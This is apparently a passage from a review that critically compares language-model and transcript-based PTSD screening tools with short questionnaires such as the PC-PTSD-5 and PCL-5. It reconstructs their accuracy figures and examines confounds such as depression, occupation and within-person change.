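Text did even worse in *Can machine learning predict PTSD symptoms from trauma narratives of children* (Giuliani, Sharp and colleagues, 2025), which used accounts from 400 people aged 7 to 17 who had gone to hospital after a trauma, 178 in the United Kingdom and 222 in a township in Cape Town. The children described the event and answered the symptom questionnaires at the same assessment, two to six weeks after the trauma, so despite its title the study did not test whether the accounts predicted later PTSD.

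The researchers trained two language models, RoBERTa and XLNet, directly on the text. They trained two simpler models on features that earlier research had linked to PTSD, such as incoherence and sensory detail. They tested all four on children whose accounts were not used in training, and measured performance by R², the share of variance in symptom scores that the predictions account for. An R² of 0 is no better than giving every child the average score, and a negative R² is worse. RoBERTa had an R² of −0.05, and LASSO, one of the simpler models, had an R² of about 0.

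Then the researchers added the children's own answers to questions about their memories of the event, such as how disorganised or vivid they were. In the UK data, LASSO's R² rose to 0.57. Most of this large improvement comes from using one questionnaire to predict another. Recurring, vivid sensory memories are very close to a symptom of PTSD, so a child who reports them on one questionnaire will tend to report intrusion on the other.

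The text may have contributed so little partly for practical reasons. The South African accounts were English translations from Xhosa, the studies used different symptom scales, and the researchers replaced slang and corrected spelling before the models saw the text. After the researchers set aside accounts for testing and tuning, the language models had only about 290 to learn from in the combined data and fewer than 130 in the UK data alone. A large model that needs no training on PTSD accounts, like the ones Kaliosis and colleagues prompted, might find more useful information in the same transcripts.

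The failure still helps in judging the assault study. Giuliani and colleagues tested their models on children whose data had not been used to build them. Kleim's team never tested its formula on new people, and a gain of a few percentage points in one group can easily disappear in another.

### Change within one person

Predicting who will be ill and predicting when a given person will get worse are different problems, and software can be good at one and useless at the other. Suppose two people fill in a daily symptom questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. Over three days, one scores 3.0, 3.2 and 2.8, and the other scores 1.4, 1.2 and 1.6. If a program predicts 3.0 for the first person and 1.4 for the second every day, its predictions will have a correlation of 0.98 with the real scores, even though they never change when a person's symptoms get worse.

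Researchers call differences between people "between-person" and changes in one person over time "within-person". PREVIA's result is entirely between-person, because each patient gave one account and had one assessment. The 9/11 oral-history study involves both, since it used differences between people's language to predict how each person's symptoms would change.

#### Words typed on a phone

*Smartphone language features may help identify adverse post-traumatic neuropsychiatric sequelae* (Vizer, Pierce and colleagues, 2025) used data from AURORA, an American project that recruited people at 33 emergency departments within three days of a trauma, most often a car crash. An app on the phones of 1,744 Android users collected the words they typed over the following six months, a median of 143 a day. To protect privacy, it kept only a daily list of words and how often each occurred, so nobody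 could reconstruct a message. Participants also answered short surveys on their phones about ten kinds of symptom, from pain to nightmares.

Hardly any of this everyday language will have been about the trauma, but it still differed between people with more and less severe symptoms. "I" words correlated with nightmares (0.24) and avoidance (0.19), and negative emotion words correlated with hyperarousal (0.28). Across all the symptoms, the correlations that passed the researchers' tests ranged in size from 0.17 to 0.34, except for one of 0.65 between sad words and anxiety.

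Language was much more weakly related to changes in a person's symptoms over time. The correlations were only 0.05 to 0.13 in size, and the researchers found them only for pain, other bodily symptoms, and a combined measure of fatigue and trouble thinking. They found no language marker that tracked changes in re-experiencing, avoidance or hyperarousal, which are the symptoms closest to the definition of PTSD.

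People who mentioned others more often had worse bodily symptoms than people who mentioned them less (0.24), but when a person began to mention others more often than before, that person's bodily symptoms tended to ease slightly (−0.06). Someone in poor health may have more carers and relatives to write about, and may also see more of their friends in a good month. A clinic that used the first finding to monitor patients would treat more frequent mentions of others as a sign of decline, when they tended to accompany a slight improvement.

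Vizer and colleagues also report that changes in language predicted worsening symptoms with a positive predictive value of 0.76 to 0.82. That would be remarkable, because only 22% to 28% of people got worse, but it does not fit the rest of their results. For mentions of illness as a sign of worsening pain, they give a sensitivity of 0.58 and a specificity of 0.42, which is exactly what random guessing would achieve. With 24% of people getting worse, the positive predictive value should be:

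(0.58 × 0.24) / (0.58 × 0.24 + 0.58 × 0.76) = 0.24

The paper reports 0.77, which is very close to the 76% of people whose pain improved, so the researchers probably swapped the labels for worsening and improvement. None of the markers did much better than chance under either labelling. Vizer and colleagues accept that the overall accuracy was not high and suggest combining markers in a more sophisticated model.

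#### How the usual test can mislead

The clearest demonstration of the problem comes from the Stony Brook health programme for World Trade Center responders. In its PTSD-STOP project, participants recorded a short video diary every day for up to 90 days, answering prompts such as one about the worst part of the day. They also rated their PTSD symptoms on a version of the PCL, with their answers averaged to a score from 1 to 5. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17,051 diary transcripts from 238 of the participants. A typical diary lasted four and a half minutes and contained about 650 words.

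The researchers first ran a small experiment on 20 people. They trained the same kind of RoBERTa-based model to estimate each day's symptom score from that day's transcript, and tested it in three ways. In each test, they compared the model's average error with that of always guessing the average score in the training data.

| Diaries in the test | Model's average error | Error from guessing the average |
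|---|---|---|
| Random days, from people also in the training data | 0.520 | 0.660 |
| Days from people the model had never seen | 0.757 | 0.619 |
| Later days, from people also in the training data | 0.455 | 0.598 |

The model did worse than no model when tested on new people (second row), although it looked useful under the usual test for such software (first row).

The reason is that a person's diaries resemble each other. If someone mentions a dog called Max and a bad knee most days, and always scores about 3, the model can learn to associate Max and the knee with a 3. This association works well for predicting scores from the same person's other diaries, but it is useless or harmful when the model scores someone else who mentions a dog.

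A model that hears the recordings could also do well on randomly chosen test days just by recognising who is speaking. Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, measured pitch, loudness and word duration in 13,600 diaries from 219 people in the same project. Each person's averages were extremely consistent across sets of recordings (0.975 or higher). But none correlated significantly with the person's average PTSD score after correction for multiple tests, and their correlations with daily ups and downs were 0.04 or less in size. The study used four basic features, so it doesn't rule out subtler signs in the voice.

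Twenty people is a very small training group, and Ganesan and colleagues got better results for people outside the training group when they trained on more. In a larger analysis that held back 48 people for testing, their language models did beat the average. The researchers then measured the two kinds of accuracy separately for one model. The between-person column below compares each person's average estimate with their average real score, and the within-person column shows how well the estimates followed a person's scores from day to day.

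| Diaries in the test | Between-person correlation | Within-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New people | 0.450 | 0.285 |
| Later days, people in the training data | 0.962 | 0.297 |
| Later days, new people | 0.468 | 0.214 |

The high figure of 0.962 mainly shows that the model had learned each person's usual level. It followed their ups and downs at best modestly. Pooling all the days gives a correlation of 0.655, which mixes the two results and so doesn't show either one separately.

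For first-time screening, the correlation of 0.450 is the relevant figure. It is close to the correlations that Kaliosis and colleagues found for language models in other responders, but it probably overstates how well the model would do with a single conversation. The model could average its estimates over about 48 diaries per person, or some 31,000 words, far more than anyone says at one appointment. For a clinic using recordings to track whether a patient is improving, the within-person correlations matter more, and a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 would account for less than a tenth of the daily variation.

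Those tests matched each diary with the same day's symptoms. When Ganesan and colleagues predicted the next day's score, using several earlier diaries generally worked better than using only the latest one. A simple average of past diaries worked best for later days from people who weren't in the training data, while a more flexible model that could pick up patterns across days did best only for people already in its training data. An emergency department has one recording of a new patient and needs to predict symptoms a month or more ahead, so it can't use any of these gains unless patients keep making recordings after they go home.

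## How transcript tools compare with questionnaires

The best short questionnaire for primary care has matched clinicians' diagnoses more closely than any transcript tool designed to detect current PTSD. This comparison is indirect, because no published study appears to have given the same patients a transcript tool, a questionnaire and a CAPS-5 interview.

### How accurate the questionnaires are

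The best evidence on the PC-PTSD-5, the five-question screen for primary care, comes from Bovin, Kimerling and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Acceptability of the Primary Care Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Screen*. They studied 396 veterans who had primary care appointments at two Veterans Affairs (VA) medical centres. A research assistant read the questions over the phone, then transferred the call to a clinician who gave the CAPS-5, a diagnostic interview, without knowing the veteran's answers. Clinicians found PTSD in 68 veterans (17%).

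With a cut-off of three yes answers, the screen caught 61 of the 68 people with PTSD (90%) and wrongly flagged 66 of the 328 without it, for a specificity of 80%. With a cut-off of four, it caught 53 (78%) and wrongly flagged 28, for a specificity of 91%. The AUC was 0.927. The higher cut-off missed 6 of the 18 women with PTSD and the lower one missed 2, so Bovin and colleagues suggest that women may need a cut-off of three.

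At the lower cut-off, most of the people whom the screen wrongly flagged for PTSD (44 of 52 men and 9 of 13 women) also screened positive for depression, suicidal thoughts, alcohol misuse or brain injury. The opening question about trauma rarely caused the screen to miss PTSD. Of the 86 veterans who answered no to it and then described a qualifying trauma in the interview, only one had PTSD.

The study's design favoured the questionnaire. The screen and the interview took place in the same phone call, so symptoms had no time to change, and a veteran who denied nightmares to the assistant would probably deny them to the clinician too. Only 31% of the veterans the researchers approached took part.

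Tiet and Tiet found slightly higher accuracy in 519 VA primary care patients, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 85%. Their reference standard was the MINI, a brief structured interview, which they had adapted to DSM-5. But the developers built the screen from the same patients' answers, so these figures are probably a little too high. Among patients with depression, specificity was only 61%.

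The 20-item PCL-5 has done less well in primary care. *Validation of the posttraumatic stress disorder checklist* tested it against the CAPS-5 in 204 primary care patients in Zimbabwe, many of them living with HIV. A cut-off of 33 gave a sensitivity of 74.5% and a specificity of 70.6%, so it missed 13 of the 51 patients with PTSD and flagged 45 who did not have it. In *The German version of the Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Checklist for DSM-5 (PCL-5)*, the same cut-off gave a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 68% in a sample where about 60% had PTSD.

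This doesn't mean that five questions work better than twenty, because veterans with no symptoms are easy to classify, and a primary care sample contains many more of them than a group in which most people have PTSD. Still, a systematic review that BMJ Best Practice cites concluded that PTSD questionnaires with fewer items and simpler scoring perform at least as well as longer ones.

The best cut-off for the PCL-5 also varies. Forkus, Raudales and colleagues (2022) recommended 31 to 33 after reviewing research on the questionnaire. But Hoeboer, Karaban and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the PCL-5 in Dutch trauma-exposed adults*, found that 16 worked best in people who had gone to an emergency department with a suspected serious injury 12 to 15 years earlier, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90%. The perfect sensitivity is weak evidence because the researchers chose the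 cut-off using the same 185 people they tested it on, and the percentages imply that only nine of them had PTSD.

Small changes to a questionnaire's cut-off can matter. *Screening for trauma‐related symptoms via a smartphone app* tested the PCL-5 in 89 police officers, 52 of whom had PTSD. Lowering the cut-off from 33 to 31 identified four more of them and added no false positives. ISTSS advises clinicians to consider the population and the purpose of screening when choosing a cut-off. But evidence from ordinary patients is scarce. In *The diagnostic accuracy of PTSD assessment instruments used in older adults*, a 2025 systematic review, only 7 of the 40 accuracy studies used samples from primary care or the general population.

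### Which comparisons are fair

The table sets these results beside those of the main transcript tools.

| Tool | People tested | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC-PTSD-5, cut-off 3 (Bovin and colleagues) | 396 VA primary care patients | CAPS-5 | 90% | 80% | 0.93 |
| PC-PTSD-5, cut-off 4 (same study) | Same patients | CAPS-5 | 78% | 91% | 0.93 |
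| PC-PTSD-5, cut-off 3 (Tiet and Tiet) | 519 VA primary care patients | Adapted MINI interview | 94% | 85% | Not given |
| PCL-5, cut-off 33 (Zimbabwe) | 204 primary care patients | CAPS-5 | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| PCL-5, cut-off 33 (Germany) | Group with about 60% PTSD | CAPS-5 | 86% | 68% | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression (Quillivic and colleagues) | 148 people exposed to the Paris attacks | Psychiatrists' ratings of a trauma interview | Not given | Not given | 0.69 |
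| GPT-5 (Kaliosis and colleagues) | 9/11 responders | Any recorded PTSD diagnosis since 2001 | Not given | Not given | 0.75 |
| Preregistered model | 346 9/11 responders | PTSD diagnosis | Not given | Not given | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1, few-shot (Chen and colleagues) | 189 interviewees | PCL-C questionnaire | About 80% | About 80% | 0.88 |
| PREVIA | 145 injured patients | CAPS-5 one month later | 95% | About 60% | Not given |

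Llama's AUC of 0.88 can't be fairly compared with the German PCL-5's slightly lower 0.85, because Llama was tested against a questionnaire and the PCL-5 against a clinical interview.

The Paris and German results are more comparable, because most people in both groups had PTSD and both reference standards depended on professional judgement. The German questionnaire scored 0.85 and the Paris transcript tool 0.69, although the Paris researchers made the task harder by counting partial PTSD as positive and cutting off each account on the night of the attacks.

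The 9/11 responders and the VA patients were also fairly similar, since both groups were mostly men in middle age or older. The software had an AUC of 0.75 or 0.76 in the responders, while the PC-PTSD-5 had an AUC of 0.93 in the VA patients. Some of this gap comes from GPT-5's reference standard, which included people who had recovered years before. Kaliosis and colleagues could have removed that problem, because their responders had also filled in the PCL, but the paper doesn't give an AUC for the PCL against the same medical records. That figure would have shown how well a questionnaire did on the same people with the same flawed standard.

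PREVIA is the only transcript tool in the table with a CAPS-5 reference standard, but it predicts PTSD a month ahead, whereas the PC-PTSD-5 screens for current PTSD. A fairer comparison would be with the short questionnaire in *Development and external validation of a short prognostic screening instrument for PTSD*, which predicts who will have PTSD a year after a trauma. The paper tested it on a second group of people, but used another questionnaire, the PCL-5, to decide which of them had PTSD. The two questionnaires may agree partly because the same person filled in both.

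### Why matching the PCL can't show an improvement on it

The same difficulty affects most research on transcript tools. Son et al., Kaliosis et al., and Chen et al. all used a version of the PCL as their main reference standard. Under this standard, the PCL is perfect by definition, so a transcript tool can at best match it.

Suppose a patient plays down their symptoms on the 17-item PCL and scores 25, but then describes frequent nightmares in conversation, and the software estimates a score of 50. A CAPS-5 interview might show that the software was closer to the truth, but a study that used the PCL as its standard would record a 25-point error.

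According to Alpay's *Are DSM‐5 and ICD‐11 posttraumatic stress disorder measures assessing the same construct?*, the PCL-5 also overlaps substantially with symptoms of depression. A tool trained to match it may do the same. A prompted model like GPT-5 can depart further from the PCL, but less so if developers choose the prompt whose results agree best with PCL scores.

A good correlation with the PCL therefore says surprisingly little about how a tool would compare with a clinician. In the German study, PCL-5 scores correlated at 0.77 with CAPS-5 severity. GPT-5's best estimates correlated at 0.52 with PCL scores. If both figures applied to one group of people, the correlation between GPT-5 and the CAPS-5 could lie anywhere in this range:

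0.52 × 0.77 ± √((1 − 0.52²) × (1 − 0.77²)) = −0.14 to 0.95

If GPT-5's scores contain no information about the clinician's rating beyond what the PCL already measures, their correlation with that rating would be 0.40, the product of GPT-5's correlation with the PCL and the PCL's correlation with the clinician's rating. The correlation would be higher if the scores also reflect things that clinicians notice but the PCL does not measure. Finding out requires a study with CAPS-5 interviews.

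Researchers can also mix up versions of the questionnaire. *Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis across Depression and Post-traumatic Stress Disorders* (2025) adds audio and video to the text of the interviews that Chen and colleagues used. It gives the range of the PCL-C as 0 to 80, which is the range of the PCL-5, and sorts people into severity bands made for the PCL-5, with "moderate" starting at 21. If the researchers applied those bands to raw PCL-C scores, a person only four points above the PCL-C minimum of 17 would count as moderately ill.

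### The ceiling on a correlation

No tool could reach a correlation of 1 with the PCL, because people don't answer the questionnaire in exactly the same way each time. Reliability measures this consistency, on a scale where 1 means no random error. The highest correlation to expect between two measures is:

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

*Differential Effects of Hazardous Drinking on Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Outcomes*, a treatment study, cites a reliability of 0.84 for the PCL-5 when people fill it in twice. Kaliosis and colleagues don't report how consistent GPT-5's estimates would be if the same responders recorded a second interview. If that reliability were 0.70, the highest expected correlation between GPT-5's estimates and PCL-5 scores would be √(0.84 × 0.70), or 0.77. GPT-5's correlation of 0.52 is about two-thirds of that. If its estimates were perfectly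 consistent, the maximum would rise to 0.92, even further above GPT-5's result.

Measurement error therefore explains some of the gap between GPT-5 and a perfect score, but far from all of it. Kaliosis and colleagues' own results for PTSD are well short of the theoretical upper limit of accuracy, although they write in their introduction that language models have approached it. The evidence they cite for that claim includes a study of well-being.

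The PCL-5 comes much closer to its ceiling with the CAPS-5, at least in Germany, where the correlation was 0.77. Hoeboer and colleagues give a retest reliability of 0.78 for CAPS-5 scores, so the ceiling is √(0.84 × 0.78), or 0.81. *Cognitive processing therapy for posttraumatic stress disorder in first responders and veterans* cites a lower correlation, 0.66, between the same two instruments.

These ceilings are approximate. Retest reliability counts real changes in symptoms between the two tests as error, which makes the ceiling too low for measures taken on the same day. The formula also assumes that the two measures' errors are unrelated. A responder who has slept badly might rate every symptom higher and also sound gloomier in the recording, which would raise the correlation without making either measure more accurate.

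### Whether language adds anything to a questionnaire

A transcript tool could be worse than the PCL and still be useful alongside it. Kaliosis and colleagues tested this with partial correlations, which measure how strongly GPT-5's estimates correlated with an outcome among people with the same PCL score.

| Outcome | Partial correlation | Share of the remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health spending in the year before the interview | 0.28 | 7.8% |
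| Mental health spending at the next visit, about a year later | 0.09 | 0.8% |
| PCL score at the next visit | 0.13 | 1.7% |

All three results were statistically significant, but in a sample this large even a very weak link can reach significance. The last two are too small to matter for an individual patient. If PCL scores have a standard deviation of 13 points and today's score correlates at 0.70 with next year's, a prediction from today's PCL alone would typically be wrong by 9.3 points. Adding GPT-5's estimate would reduce that error to 9.2 points.

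Even this small gain might not come from anything special about language. Because each PCL score contains random error, almost any second measure of PTSD should improve the prediction a little, including a second PCL. If patients filled in the PCL again a few days later and the two scores correlated at 0.84, the second score would have a partial correlation of 0.29 with next year's score in the example above. Adding it would cut the typical error to 8.9 points, a much bigger improvement than GPT-5's.

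#### Spending as an outcome

The correlation of 0.28 with current spending is more substantial, but "current" is misleading because Kaliosis and colleagues added up the cost of mental health services over the 12 months before the interview. A responder who says "my therapist thinks I'm doing better" reveals that care in the transcript, while the PCL has no question about treatment. GPT-5's scores may therefore partly reflect who was already a patient, which is of little use for finding people whom doctors have missed.

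The same explanation could account for the link with future spending. Someone who sees a therapist this year is likely to see one next year, and the researchers controlled for PCL scores but not for earlier spending. The correlation with future spending was 0.268 before they controlled for PCL scores, so most of GPT-5's apparent ability to predict spending came from information that the questionnaire also contained.

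Kaliosis and colleagues also report that the quarter of responders with the highest GPT-5 estimates accounted for about half of future spending, but the paper doesn't give the same figure for the quarter with the highest PCL scores. *Replicability and Validity of a New Artificial-Intelligence Assessment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that spending was $696.50 higher for each standard deviation increase in its language score. Its abstract doesn't report whether this association held after accounting for the PCL.

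Spending is a poor measure of need. A person with severe PTSD who avoids all treatment costs less than someone with milder symptoms who sees a therapist every week. If a clinic gave priority to the patients with the highest predicted costs, it could miss the people that screening is meant to find. Kaliosis and colleagues advise caution in using cost to measure need. Their cost figures also came from the health programme's records, which may not include care that responders received elsewhere.

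Research on other conditions provides better evidence for free text. In *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (2025), language models scored people's written answers, and in 9 of 12 comparisons those scores correlated with sick leave and health care visits at least as strongly as rating scales did. Those outcomes have some of the same problems as spending, and the study did not cover PTSD. But the results suggest that written answers could contain useful information that a rating scale loses, particularly when people write about the condition itself.

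### Speech or a short form

Kaliosis and colleagues argue that patients who speak freely can convey emotion, context and experiences that a fixed list of symptoms misses. They also note that many clinicians already rely on unstructured interviews. One member of the team co-founded and holds shares in a company that uses language to diagnose mental health problems. The argument is plausible, and a patient who doesn't know whether their distress counts as "moderate" or "quite a bit" may find it easier to describe a bad night.

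Transcript tools still depend partly on what patients choose to disclose. Someone who hides nightmares on a form can also leave them out of a conversation. The form at least includes a question about nightmares, so the doctor knows whether the patient denied having them.

The PC-PTSD-5 is also free and usually takes less than five minutes, according to *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors*, while the responders' recordings averaged 7.5 minutes. A doctor can see which questions produced a positive result and ask about them. The questionnaire's scores are about as consistent as the PCL-5's, with a retest reliability of 0.83 in *Development and Validation of the Safety Behavior Assessment Form-PTSD Scale*. In Bovin and colleagues' study, 84% of patients said they would be comfortable answering the questions at a primary care visit, and they were most comfortable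 when their own doctor asked.

Transcript tools may be most useful for people who have trouble with forms. Tiet and Tiet found that the PC-PTSD-5's sensitivity was 81% in patients with no more than a high school education, compared with 98% in those who had been to college. The 81% estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 54% to 96%), and nobody has shown that a transcript tool would do better with these patients.

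A clinic could also use both, running a transcript tool only on patients who screen positive on the questionnaire. In Bovin and colleagues' study, 127 veterans screened positive at a cut-off of three, and 61 of them had PTSD. A transcript tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% in this group would rule out about 53 of the 66 false positives but miss about 12 of the 61 real cases. Raising the questionnaire's cut-off to four ruled out 38 false positives and missed 8 cases, which is about the same number of false positives removed per missed case, without a second tool. The 80% figure is also optimistic, because everyone in this group has reported several symptoms, and Chen and colleagues' tools made most of their mistakes on people with moderate symptoms.

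## Age, occupation, depression and other confounds

A transcript tool's results can match PTSD questionnaire scores for reasons that have little to do with PTSD. A confound is a characteristic, such as a person's job, that affects both how people talk and how they score, and so creates a misleading link between the two. Researchers can rule out some confounds with statistics, but the 9/11 oral-history study was too small for this to work well. Depression is the hardest confound to deal with because it shares symptoms with PTSD and often accompanies it.

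### A tool that detects the job

Suppose a clinic monitors 100 police officers and 100 construction workers who responded to the same disaster, and 10 of the officers and 30 of the construction workers have PTSD. This gap is realistic, since probable PTSD has been about three times as common among non-police World Trade Center responders as among police. Now suppose a tool has learned only to recognise police vocabulary, such as "precinct" and "sergeant", and flags everyone who doesn't use it.

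This tool would flag all the construction workers and none of the officers. It would catch 30 of the 40 people with PTSD (a sensitivity of 75%) and clear 90 of the 160 without it (a specificity of 56%). Its AUC would be 0.66, and its flags would have a correlation of 0.25 with PTSD, not far below the significant results in the oral-history study. Yet it could not distinguish people with PTSD from those without it in either occupation, and it would flag everyone in a family practice that had no police among its patients.

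Police officers may also play down their symptoms on the PCL because they fear for their careers. Their scores would then be too low, and a tool trained on those scores would learn to clear people who sound like police. This version of the problem is harder to fix because adjusting the PCL scores could not reveal the error, though a confidential interview with an independent clinician might.

Language probably adds some information beyond background facts, since the preregistered models tested on 346 responders identified PTSD better than demographics and trauma exposure alone.

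### What adjustment can do with 75 people

Adjusting for a confound means comparing people who are alike on it, such as officers with other officers. For a single confound, the adjusted correlation is:

(r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √((1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between language and PTSD, r₂ between language and the confound, and r₃ between PTSD and the confound. Suppose a language marker correlates at 0.20 with PTSD and at 0.80 with working in construction, which itself correlates at 0.25 with PTSD. The numerator is 0.20 − 0.80 × 0.25 = 0, so the job accounts for the whole correlation between the marker and PTSD. If that correlation had been 0.40, the adjusted figure would be 0.34, and most of it would remain.

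Son and colleagues sensibly adjusted for age, gender, occupation, time since the attacks and, in the analysis of later change, the PCL score at the interview. But their data limit how well these adjustments can remove confounding.

Gender is the clearest case, because only six of the 75 people (8%) were women. Given how much PCL scores varied in the group, the difference between the women's and men's average scores has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The researchers therefore had little idea how gender affected symptoms in this group and could not remove its effect with any precision.

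The occupation groups were more even, since 49% of the 75 responders were police. But the regression has a single term for occupation, which suggests that the researchers only distinguished police from everyone else. The non-police responders were a mixed group. Chen, Salim and colleagues (2020), in *The Burden of Subthreshold Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in World Trade Center Responders*, call them "nontraditional" responders and give construction workers as an example. Adjusting only for whether someone was police would not account for differences between a construction worker and a volunteer nurse.

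Son and colleagues did not adjust for education, race or the severity of responders' exposure to the disaster, all of which are likely confounds. They cite earlier research linking the severity of exposure to later health. Someone who spent months digging through the rubble has different experiences to describe than someone who directed traffic for a day, and probably a different risk of PTSD.

### Why some effects grew

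In the oral-history study, adjustment nearly doubled the link between anxious language and later change in symptoms, although adjustment usually weakens a link. A supplementary table in Son and colleagues' 2020 preprint shows the effect of each adjustment separately, but its coefficients differ slightly from those in the published paper.

| Adjusted for | Anxious language | Depressive language | "We" words | Word length |
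|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Occupation | 0.17 | 0.00 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Time since the attacks | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Gender | 0.21 | 0.05 | −0.33 | −0.35 |
| Age | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.37 | −0.36 |
| PCL score at the interview | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.37 | −0.34 |
| All five | 0.31 | 0.17 | −0.37 | −0.36 |

Statisticians call this growth suppression. It happens when a third variable hides part of a link by pulling in the opposite direction. The main suppressor here is the PCL score at the interview. Responders with high scores used more anxious language (a correlation of 0.26), but their scores also tended to fall more afterwards. The preprint does not give that second correlation, but a value of about −0.29 reproduces the adjusted coefficient for anxious language:

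(0.16 − 0.26 × −0.29) / (1 − 0.26²) = 0.25

The same value reproduces the coefficient of 0.13 for depressive language, so it is probably right. Among all responders, then, the anxious talkers' high starting scores partly hid their tendency to do worse later, but comparing people with equal starting scores reveals it.

A less favourable explanation for the increase is random error in the PCL. For example, two responders might have symptoms that never change. One talks anxiously and has a true PCL level of 40, and the other talks calmly and has a true level of 30. By chance, both score 35 on the day of the interview. At later check-ups, the anxious talker scores 40 and the calm one 30. An analysis that treats them as starting from the same point would find that anxious language predicted worsening, although neither got worse.

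This would happen with any language measure that correlates with current severity, and the results fit that pattern. Depressive language had no link with later change until the researchers adjusted for the interview score, which raised the coefficient to 0.13. The interview score was also the first point on each person's trajectory, so an unusually high score made the line slope downwards, which makes the problem more serious. Adjusting for a PCL score from before the interview and leaving the interview score out of the slope would have avoided most of this problem.

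Gender and age account for the rest of the increase. Adjusting for gender alone raised the coefficient for anxious language from 0.16 to 0.21, but the group included only six women, so one or two of them could have caused that change. After correction for multiple tests, the result was significant only when the researchers made all five adjustments together.

Adjusting for occupation left the coefficient for "we" words unchanged. A simple difference between police and others therefore does not explain why people who said "we" tended to improve, even though officers who worked in teams may well say it more often.

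Marriage was another possible explanation, because a married person has more reason to say "we" and may also have more support at home. Son and colleagues added marital status to the other adjustments, and the coefficient for "we" words stayed at −0.37. They conclude that pronouns reflect an orientation toward oneself and others that goes beyond marital status. The result rules out marriage as the main explanation, at least in these 75 people, but relationships with friends, children or colleagues could still explain the association.

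In their conclusion, the researchers make the larger claim that the language measures offer insights beyond "even questionnaire-based depression measures". The main text describes no adjustment for a depression questionnaire. The preprint's three supplementary tables cover only the five adjustments above and marital status, and the published article cites its three supplementary tables for the same two purposes. The researchers may have meant the PCL, which includes symptoms such as loss of interest. But a PCL score is a poor substitute for a measure of depression, and the claim has no visible support.

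### Whether the tools detect depression instead

Chen and colleagues provide the most worrying evidence on depression. The 189 people Ellie interviewed had also completed the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression questionnaire, and 42 of them counted as depressed. Llama, given no worked examples, detected PTSD with an F1 of 0.861 among those 42 people and 0.419 among the other 147. All six methods in the first version of the paper did better among people with depression, but the comparison means little for the three trained models, because their test group probably included only about eight such people.

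Chen and colleagues offer several explanations. People with both PTSD and depression may express distress more openly, the language of the two conditions may overlap, and people with both had more severe PTSD. The prompt's list of symptoms may also have steered the model towards depression. Chen and colleagues don't mention a simpler explanation, that F1 depends heavily on how common PTSD is in the group.

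#### Reconstructing the errors

The published figures reveal most of what happened. F1 equals twice the number of detected cases, divided by that same number plus all the errors. Across the whole group, Llama detected 44 of the 56 people with PTSD, missed 12 and wrongly flagged 34 others. The only plausible split of the detected cases is 31 with depression and 13 without:

With depression: 62 / (62 + 10 errors) = 0.861

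Without depression: 26 / (26 + 36 errors) = 0.419

The split between missed cases and false positives is less certain. The numbers in the table below are estimates from the few-shot results, and those marked "about" could be off by two or so.

| | PTSD, flagged | PTSD, missed | No PTSD, flagged | No PTSD, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With depression (42 people) | 31 | about 5 | about 5 | 1 |
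| Without depression (147 people) | 13 | about 7 | about 29 | 98 |

About 36 of the 42 people with depression therefore had PTSD (86%), compared with about 20 of the other 147 (14%). A tool that ignored the transcripts and flagged everyone would have an F1 of about 0.92 in the depressed group and 0.24 in the rest, a wider gap than Llama's. The few-shot model's F1 of 0.921 among people with depression is no better than flagging all of them.

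Prevalence can't explain everything, because sensitivity does not depend on it. Llama detected about 86% of PTSD cases among people with depression and about 65% among those without it. Severity probably accounts for much of this difference, because severe cases are easier to detect. The median PCL-C score was 59.5 among people with both conditions and 49.5 among those with PTSD alone. But symptoms shared by the two conditions add points to the PCL-C, so part of the ten-point difference may come from depression itself.

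The false positives are the best evidence that the model confuses PTSD with depression. It wrongly flagged about five of the six people who had depression without PTSD, compared with 23% of people with neither condition. It flagged depressed people at much the same rate whether or not they had PTSD. With only six people, the 95% confidence interval for five out of six runs from 36% to almost 100%. These people may also have had PTSD symptoms just short of the threshold. Still, a tool that could separate PTSD from depression should have cleared more than one of them.

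A comparison with the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression questionnaire, supports the same point. Counting everyone it identified as depressed as a PTSD case would have caught about 36 of the 56 people with PTSD and wrongly flagged about six others. The F1 would be about 0.73, as good as any transcript tool achieved on these interviews, including a model with 405 billion parameters. The PHQ-8 has an advantage here, since people filled it in alongside the PCL-C and may have answered both in a similar way.

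Chen and colleagues may also have put some people with depression in the group without it. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, describe the same collection of interviews as having public depression labels for 42 depressed people and 100 others. The organisers of a competition had withheld the labels for the remaining 47. The 100 and the 47 add up to 147, the size of Chen and colleagues' group without depression. If Chen and colleagues counted the missing labels as "not depressed", that group includes some people with depression, and these figures don't fully show the overlap between the two conditions.

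#### Evidence that the scores are specific to PTSD

Kaliosis and colleagues tested the broader worry that language models simply detect distress. In the 705 responders who had completed a questionnaire about negative emotions such as fear and irritability, the model's estimates correlated at 0.634 with PCL scores and only 0.384 with negative emotions, and chance does not explain the difference. PCL scores and negative emotions correlated with each other at 0.498. Adjusting for negative emotions gives:

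(0.634 − 0.384 × 0.498) / √((1 − 0.384²) × (1 − 0.498²)) = 0.553

The shared variance falls from 40% to 31%, so about three-quarters of it remains. This is strong evidence that the estimates reflect more than a bad mood. Error in the emotion questionnaire would mean the adjustment misses some of the influence of emotion, but not much. If a fifth of the variance in the questionnaire's scores were noise, the corrected correlation would still be about 0.53. The adjustment may even remove too much, because fear and irritability are part of PTSD.

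A scale of negative emotions captures only part of depression. A depressed person may feel flat and take no pleasure in anything without feeling especially afraid or irritable. Kaliosis and colleagues did not adjust for scores on a depression questionnaire.

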